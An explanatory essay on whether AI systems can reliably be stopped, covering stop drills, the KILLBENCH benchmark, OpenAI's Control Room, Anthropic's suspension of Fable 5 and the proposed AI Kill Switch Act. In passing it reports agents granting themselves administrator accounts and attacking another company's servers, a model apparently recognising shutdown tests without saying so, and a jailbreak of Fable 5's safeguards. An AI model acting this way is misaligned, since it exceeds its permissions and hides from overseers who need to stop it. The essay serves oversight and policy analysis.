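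Some changes deserve a full drill immediately. Eurasia Review suggests reassessing a system after it gains a new model, tool or permission, after a change in how it delegates work, and before its authority grows. Changes nobody recorded would not trigger a drill. The agents at OpenAI created administrator accounts themselves, so a count of approved changes would have been too low.

### What 30 successful drills prove

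A company that has tested its stop in 30 drills without a failure can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 10 percent. If the stop fails at a rate *q*, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − q)³⁰, which is 5 percent when *q* is 9.5 percent. The company would need 299 successes in a row to rule out failure rates above 1 percent, and about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1 percent.

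At one drill a month, 30 drills take two and a half years. A company that makes ten changes a day will have made more than 6,000 changes by then, so the first drills will have tested a system that has since been mostly replaced. The automatic test could pass 299 times in six weeks, but each pass shows only that the stop worked on one temporary copy under easy conditions.

The calculation also assumes that a real emergency resembles the drills. Thirty stops on quiet weekday mornings provide little evidence that a stop would work on a Saturday night when the login service is down. The company would learn more from ten drills under different conditions than from thirty identical ones, even though the formula gives a weaker result for ten.

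### Can text on a web page stop an agent?

A stop drill requires control over the system. When someone else's agent attacks a website, the site's owner lacks that control but can decide what the agent reads there. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tests whether text in a web page can make an agent halt. In its benchmark, KILLBENCH, the text reaches the agent the same way as in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent is likely to read.

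The current version has 550 prompts that ask an agent to do something harmful, such as collecting personal data or looking for security weaknesses, on one of seven test websites. The prompts use ten known tricks for getting a model to accept a forbidden request. The researchers put the stopping text on the second page each agent visited and counted a success only if the agent halted on first reading it, before any harmful action. They left out runs in which the agent had already refused. They also gave an agent 250 legitimate tasks to see whether the stopping text would halt those.

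| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| AutoGuard: hidden text, chosen by an automated search, that leads the model to judge its task illegitimate | 47% | 22% |
| Direct command to stop | 46% | 1% |
| Legal notice citing computer-crime laws | 23% | 2% |
| String of characters optimised against another model | 4% | 48% |

The figures for malicious runs are averages over several models and types of agent, and results varied widely among them. The legitimate tasks used only GPT-5.2. AutoGuard halted 98 percent of runs by an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could see images. Averaged across all four texts, the halt rate was 46 percent for GPT-5.2 and 9 percent for Gemma 4. When the attacker's system prompt told agents to ignore such text, AutoGuard's average fell to 16 percent. The researchers ran each combination only once because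 of the cost, so small differences, such as 47 versus 46 percent, mean little.

The most discouraging result is in the last column. The direct command stopped malicious agents fairly often, but it also stopped nearly every agent doing legitimate work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of their texts is ready to be used as a selective stop. They suggest that site owners could limit the damage by placing the text only where harm is most likely, such as on payment pages.

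A high score on KILLBENCH would not show that a stop reaches every running copy. To be stopped this way, an agent must read the text and then comply. To test only compliance, the researchers made sure that every agent saw the text. If a message reached 40 of the refund assistant's 44 copies and 98 percent of those complied, 89 percent of all copies would halt. Even if the message reached all 44, and each had an independent 98 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them halted would be only 41 percent. The benchmark also does not check for programs the agent started earlier or keys that still work.

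An operator who controls the payment service should revoke the key. But staff might also be able to stop the analyst's copy, which reads requests from the shared queue, by putting a message there telling any copy that reads it to stop. They could do this before they know where the copy is, but they couldn't be sure it would comply.

### The objections to drills

Drills interrupt service. Stopping the refund assistant for two hours every month takes it offline for 24 hours a year, or 0.3 percent of the time, and customers have to wait or speak to a person. An exercise can also go wrong. In 2011, Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million because of test data left over from an exercise.

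The usual answer is to test in stages, stopping one copy first, then a few, then all of those in one region at a quiet hour. This limits both the harm and what staff can learn. If all the copies share one credential, staff can't revoke it for only some of them, so no partial test covers revocation, the most important step. Giving each copy its own identity would make staged tests more realistic. A full drill also lets people practise carrying on essential work without the AI, which Eurasia Review recommends so that dependence on it never becomes a reason not to stop it.

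A drill may also overstate how prepared staff are if they know when it will happen. If it is always on the first Tuesday of the month, the right engineer will be at her desk with the instructions open. Unannounced drills help, and one of the SANS Institute's questions is whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday. Planners can also withhold the faulty agent's name so that staff have to identify it themselves. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". At OpenAI, such a drill could show whether staff pause an activity within the company's 30-minute limit. Staff need a quick way to check whether an alarm is a drill, and they should treat it as real until they know.

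A model can also recognise a test. Lee and colleagues note that audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found signs that the model could tell when a shutdown scenario was an evaluation, without saying so. If a model behaves well only in tests, the tests will overstate the reliability of any stop that depends on its cooperation. Tests of a stop that revokes keys are much less affected, unless the model obtains new keys between drills.

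The most serious objection to drills is that they cover easy cases, such as a refund assistant that is working properly and does not resist, when people most need a stop for an agent that does. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Operators can study harder cases in an isolated replica by telling an agent to keep itself running, giving it an administrator's key or taking the login service offline. According to The Vanguard USA, the federal guidance recommends having both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, but would allow AI attackers only where their actions could not harm critical systems.

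A replica built from the inventory leaves out copies that the inventory doesn't list, so a company also needs to run live drills and should add whatever it finds to the replica.

### Do developers publish the results?

No large AI developer appears to have published the results of a stop drill. OpenAI has come closest to giving a performance figure. *Control Room*, announced on November 9, 2026, describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system appears to be the company-wide halting tool OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face breach.

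According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), each research job obtains an identification number from OpenAI's Control Room and sends it with every request for a model's output. The inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has terminated the job. The engines store recent permissions to reduce the number of checks, so a termination can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this last rule already covered research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days.

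This is a sensible design, because it doesn't rely on the job to stop itself or on a list of machines that need a command. The 35-second maximum is OpenAI's own figure, though, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has released no independent results under different conditions. OpenAI also hasn't said how often it has used the system. The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives an instruction. On July 19, OpenAI's responders took more than five and a half hours to act on an alert, and a faster switch would have saved little of that time.

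Control Room also leaves some activity running. CIOL explains that the research process may continue after it loses access to the model, so a program that an agent has already launched could keep working. An engine set up outside the system would run without a permission check. OpenAI says it constantly checks for models running this way, according to The Insider, but has not reported how well the checks work.

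Accounts of real incidents are the nearest substitute for drill results. Eurasia Review reports that the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a test on July 28, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This was only one stop, and the team that made it was already running the test. OpenAI could provide stronger evidence by having someone start a harmless model outside Control Room without telling the staff who look for such models, then publishing how long the staff took to find it.

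## Who can stop a model, and what must they prove?

OpenAI can halt its research jobs through Control Room because the company operates the machines they depend on. Once a developer sells a model or publishes its weights, other organisations may run copies on machines the developer can't reach. Several parties then share the power to stop the model, and each has evidence only about its own copies.

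### Who can halt a model in each place it runs

| Where the model runs | Who can end inference | What the developer can do | What the developer can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | End every copy it can find | What its own records show |
| Cloud partner's platform | Cloud company | Ask the cloud company to withdraw the model | What the cloud company confirms |
| Customer's closed network | Customer | Usually nothing, unless the software needs permission from outside | What the customer lets it inspect |
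| Downloaded weights | Anyone running a copy, on their own machines | Stop offering the download | Nothing about existing copies |

These powers cover only the model, not the harness that uses it. A supplier can only withhold the model, and the harness may then call another one. Wherever the model runs, the company with the refund assistant can shut down its own harness or revoke its keys.

Customers may not know which row they are in. When AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on June 9, it offered two routes to the model. Amazon Bedrock keeps customers' data within AWS infrastructure. Anthropic operates the other, Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS handles billing and login. Because Amazon sends the bill in both cases, a customer could easily call the wrong company in an emergency. On the second route, AWS could presumably lock users out but not stop any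 copy of the model.

A developer whose model runs on several hosts needs all of them to withdraw it before it is fully stopped. Suppose a model runs on five hosts, and each has a 95 percent chance of withdrawing it within an hour. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five do so is about 77 percent.

If a model runs on a closed network, its supplier has no connection through which to send a stop command. The supplier could build in a lease, so that the model stops unless the customer loads a fresh permission every month, but customers with critical work, such as armed forces, may refuse to depend on one. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that Anthropic had been in a dispute with the US defence department for months over extra guardrails it wanted on military use of its tools, and that contract talks had broken down. A guardrail limits what a model will do, whereas an off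 switch would let the supplier withdraw it entirely. A commander could reasonably object to a switch that a company might use, or trigger by mistake, during an operation. Without such a switch, only the customer can stop the model, and outsiders have to take the customer's word that it has stopped.

A model is harder to stop once its weights have been downloaded. Ansari points out that there is no shared system for monitoring a model that runs on a consumer's machine without network supervision. He sees control of the chips as the fallback. Some networks also split a single request among machines in several countries, so no single operator runs the whole computation. Anyone who can retrain a model may be able to remove controls built into its weights, though controls outside the model, such as a gateway that checks each request, can survive.

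Ansari also reviewed four large suppliers' documentation on switching models off. OpenAI promises notice by email and on its website before it retires a model. AWS and Google have standard procedures for ending a service, and Google has extra terms for revoking access to certain advanced models, including Fable. Anthropic describes how it slows, suspends or terminates access for customers who break its rules. Most of this covers planned retirement or misconduct by a single customer. Withdrawing a model from everyone within hours is a different task, which Anthropic had to do three weeks after the date of the documents Ansari reviewed.

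### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only a few trusted partners received Mythos 5 for defensive security work. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

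The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

The location controls that suppliers document would not have helped. Anthropic's customers can choose to have their requests processed in the United States or anywhere in the world, but that setting contains no information about the user's citizenship.

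Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time (21:21 UTC). Outage-tracking services kept copies of the notices that followed. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice, Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the one from AWS, and Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) reproduces the one from Notion, a workplace software company.

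| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the order | – |
| June 13, 00:50 | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| June 13, 01:26 | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
| June 13, 03:04 | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min |

The time given for Anthropic's notice assumes that IsDown uses UTC. All three times are for announcements, so access may have ended earlier in some places and later in others. Still, the times suggest that a cooperative developer can withdraw a model from its own products, and start a withdrawal at a cloud partner, within an evening. The Next Web (2026) lists the affected Anthropic products as Claude.ai, the Claude API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

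Anthropic's older models stayed available, as the order allowed. Notion's users could no longer choose Fable 5 for their personal agents, but custom agents that had been using it switched to Claude Opus 4.8. The switch was harmless because the government had objected to two models, not to Notion's agents. But if the agents themselves had been misbehaving, the switch would have kept them running, as Nguyen, the Florida law professor, warned.

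Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some organisations in Anthropic's closed security programme could still use Mythos Preview, an experimental version. The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so this access did not necessarily breach it. But it shows why an order should identify checkpoints as well as products. If the government had named only Fable 5, Anthropic could have complied while the same underlying model stayed available as Mythos 5.

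It was also a suspension of access, not a deletion. Anthropic kept the weights and later put both models back into service. Its statements cover user access but not whether any copies kept running inside the company. The companies' notices also include no independent confirmation that every copy had stopped serving customers.

On June 26, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1 and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. It had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Citing a letter seen by Reuters, DW reports that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and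 address security risks proactively. That condition concerns safeguards against misuse, and meeting it would not show whether Anthropic could find and stop every copy next time.

### Four tests for a legal duty

A law could require that a way to stop an AI model exist, that it be documented, that it be tested before an emergency, or that it be shown afterwards to have worked. The last two requirements are much more demanding, because a company can buy a shutdown mechanism and describe it accurately without finding out that it leaves some copies of the model running.

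Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. The table compares it with the EU's AI Act and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023).

| | Must a stop exist? | Must someone document it? | Must someone test it before an emergency? | Must someone show that it worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes, where appropriate and proportionate | Yes | The supplier must test the system, but the Act sets no separate drill for the stop | No specific duty after a stop |
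| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended | Recommends regular safety evaluation | No specific duty |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Not expressly | No | Yes, after an emergency order |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Suppliers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 11, the supplier must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the system's architecture and human oversight measures, and include signed and dated test reports.

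Like an AI bill of materials, the documents that the Act requires describe a product but not how many copies of it a customer runs. The Act also requires suppliers to test high-risk systems before sale, and a careful supplier would test the stop button too. But pressing the button on a test copy wouldn't reveal copies that a customer had forgotten.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery. Even then, the refund assistant would probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act does not list paying refunds as a high-risk use. For general-purpose models such as Claude, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power is the nearest European equivalent of the Commerce Department's order.

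NIST's framework advises organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems and to have ways to deactivate those that do not perform as intended, with staff who know their responsibilities. It covers the inventory better than the EU's Act does, and the inventory is where the refund assistant's stop fails. But no company has to follow the framework, the 2026 federal guidance that recommends drills, or the NCSC's advice in the UK.

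### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so the introduced version may differ in its details. The draft would cover a company that operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, offers that system to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates.

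The company with the refund assistant would therefore have no duties under the bill, but its model supplier might. A cloud company could also qualify, since it may operate another developer's model, sell access to it and earn enough from it. This would be useful because the government could then send an order directly to the company running the machines.

A model could fall below the bill's $100 million threshold without any change to its abilities if cloud computing gets cheaper. The threshold depends on the prevailing market price of cloud computing, which the Secretary of Homeland Security would determine. Suppose a model took 50 million chip-hours to develop. At $2.50 an hour, the computing is worth $125 million and the bill covers the model. If the price falls to $1.90, the computing is worth $95 million and the model could lose coverage, unless the Secretary uses the price at the time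 of training. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could correct this.

### What a company would have to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

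The Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, the system's data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

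That last step, the audit, is the best part of the bill, because a government inspector who compared cloud bills and payment logs with the company's account could discover copies that the company's inventory left out. But the bill sets no deadline for the audit, and it requires the company to confirm the shutdown only "as soon as practicable." It also doesn't define "shut down." A company might confirm that it had stopped every copy on its own servers while a cloud partner was still serving the model, and there would be reasonable arguments both that it had complied and that it hadn't.

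Preserving the weights is sensible because investigators need to know what they are investigating. But someone could use the preserved weights to load the model again, so the audit should cover restarts as well as the original copies.

Little of this evidence would become public. Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submit. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the company and the actions ordered, but would not have to include the result of the audit. Congress could therefore learn that the government had ordered a shutdown without learning whether the shutdown worked.

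### Would the bill have applied to the events of 2026?

A press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to two events, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the suspension of Fable 5. The draft's definitions probably would not have allowed an emergency order in either case.

A covered incident is any of the following, if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing": interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or a loss of control.

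OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of structured testing, since they were still trying to complete their assigned tasks. The government could answer that an attack on another company's servers is outside any test. The draft partly supports the government, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and this environment was no longer under control. But it does not define "other structured testing", so a company that wanted to delay a shutdown could litigate what the term means.

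The exclusion has a good purpose. Researchers deliberately test whether models will resist being shut down, and companies would run fewer of these tests if every time a model succeeded counted as a national incident. A narrower exclusion that covered only behaviour within the test environment would serve the same purpose, but would no longer exclude cases where an agent reached someone else's server.

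The Fable 5 case is an even poorer match for the bill. The reported problem was that people could get around the model's safeguards, not that the model had pursued a goal of its own. Anthropic said at the time that it had received no report of a bypass causing harm. The emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred, and a vulnerability that nobody has exploited would not normally count as one. The bill would give the government a more suitable power than export controls for some emergencies, but apparently not for the Fable 5 case, in which its sponsors describe the use of export law as awkward.

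### Thirty days to repair a broken stop

Companies that break the rules would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. But a violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it.

This exception covers the whole section of the law, including emergency orders. Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown and the shutdown fails because of a technical defect. If the company discovers the defect that day and repairs it 30 days later, it could argue that it never broke the law. It would then avoid penalties of $600 million at the maximum rate.

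An incomplete inventory might also count as a technical defect. If a company missed a checkpoint for six days after an emergency order, as OpenAI did after its July shutdown, its confirmation to the Secretary would be false for those six days. But if the missed checkpoint counted as a technical defect, the company could erase the violation by stopping the checkpoint promptly after discovering it.

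There is a case for some leniency, because a company that expects a fine for every fault has a reason not to look for faults. The exception makes it safer to hold a drill and admit that it failed, but the bill does not require drills. The 30 days start at discovery, so a company that never tests whether it can stop its model may discover a defect only when an order arrives. The exception would make more sense if it covered defects that a company finds in its own tests and excluded those that first appear during an emergency.

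### Could rulemaking fill the gap?

The Secretary could try to require tests under the bill as written. The rule must make companies "maintain" a technical capability, and in ordinary English, maintaining a fire alarm includes checking that it rings. The rule could therefore define maintenance to include a drill every year and after major changes. The Secretary could also subpoena documents, which would make it risky for a company to falsely claim that it had tested a stop.

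A company could object that the bill's list of what the rule must require does not include testing. It could add that the bill separately requires the Secretary to publish, within 180 days, *voluntary* standards for shutting systems down, which suggests that Congress meant to leave the details to companies. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, US courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation merely because a law is ambiguous. A testing rule might survive in court, but putting the requirement in the bill would be safer.

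Rulemaking could not remove the 30-day exception or the exclusion for structured testing, because both would be part of the law itself. The Secretary could interpret "technical defect" narrowly, though a court might disagree.

The missing requirement is for a covered company to test, at set intervals, whether it can stop its working systems, including models hosted by cloud partners. The company would measure the result with evidence from outside the system and report every copy that kept running. This would cost more than a written assurance, but the government plans to gather much the same evidence after an emergency, and that evidence would be more useful beforehand.

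### The case for a mandatory stop

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the bill's supporters, says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is a weak reason to prefer one bill over another, because most people will support an off switch in the abstract, and the press release does not mention whether the pollsters asked about costs, open weights or the government's power to use the switch.

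Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares stops to the brakes on a car. He predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build stops, and it is less clear why they need a law. A better version of the argument is that customers can't tell whether a claimed stop works. They would pay more for reliable control only if someone they trusted had checked it, and a law could require that check.

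Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 suggests that a large developer can already cut off users within hours. If the bill only required developers to have this ability, it might change little for such a company. Requiring verification would change more, because nobody outside the company can currently tell whether the withdrawal reached every copy of the model.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It objected to the June order on the grounds that the process should rest on a statute and be transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The letter it received gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says it was given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, every model it tried, including older and smaller ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5.

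### The case against

Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases of frontier models. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the June order did make a model unavailable for more than two weeks, and Anthropic said that model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The bill is meant to limit such disruption. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and could base the rule on graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability, or moving work to a backup or an earlier version. Notion's switch to Opus 4.8 shows how the last option can keep a service running. Switching models also lets a faulty agent keep running after its original model is stopped, so an order should specify whether fallbacks may continue.

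Critics also have reason to worry about who controls the power to stop a model. The June order came during a separate feud between Anthropic and the defence department. The timing does not prove that the feud influenced the order, and officials did have a report of a bypass. But a company in that position will find it hard to trust the government's motives, especially when the letter gives no reasons. Governments can also restrict a model without a formal order. Fortune reported that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a request from the Trump administration and gave early access to government-approved partners.

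A statute could make this power easier to challenge. Under the bill, the Secretary has to find that a covered incident has occurred, and the company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Reconsideration is slow for an online service. A company that used the full 48 hours could wait another five days for an answer while the order stayed in force, and silence would count as a refusal. Keeping the order in force is defensible when a model is causing deaths, since pausing it automatically would defeat the purpose of an emergency order, but it is harder to defend when the finding is mistaken.

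A stop that reaches every copy of a model at once is also attractive to attackers. Someone who stole the credentials could shut down a service that hospitals and banks depend on. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, but waiting for the second approval takes time, especially if one of them may be asleep. It seems a reasonable compromise to let a single engineer use a narrower stop immediately and require the second approval only for a full shutdown.

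### Open weights

None of these arrangements can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A law that requires every developer to be able to shut down its most capable models in effect bans publishing their weights. If the law covers only hosted models, it may push some customers towards downloadable models that nobody can withdraw. The draft bill leaves much of this choice to the Secretary, who, when updating the definitions, would have to consider how developers make weights available. The bill might not cover a developer that only offered downloads, because it refers to APIs, hosted services and "other similar" mechanisms.

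In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compare plans for an international halt on dangerous AI development. They conclude that most of these plans depend on better security and limits on open release, because the spread of model weights could make control impossible. They see no technical obstacle to governments limiting open release. Alternatives that would keep some control over published models, such as making them run only on particular chips or preventing anyone from retraining them for dangerous uses, have no working prototypes.

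Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. They argue that acting early would require less intrusion than trying to control dangerous models after release, which might be impossible. The argument is persuasive about timing, since weights can still be published after a delay but can't be recalled once published. It doesn't establish which models are dangerous enough to justify a limit, and openly available weights have benefits. For example, outside researchers such as Gao and colleagues can run trusted copies of a model and test commercial services against them.
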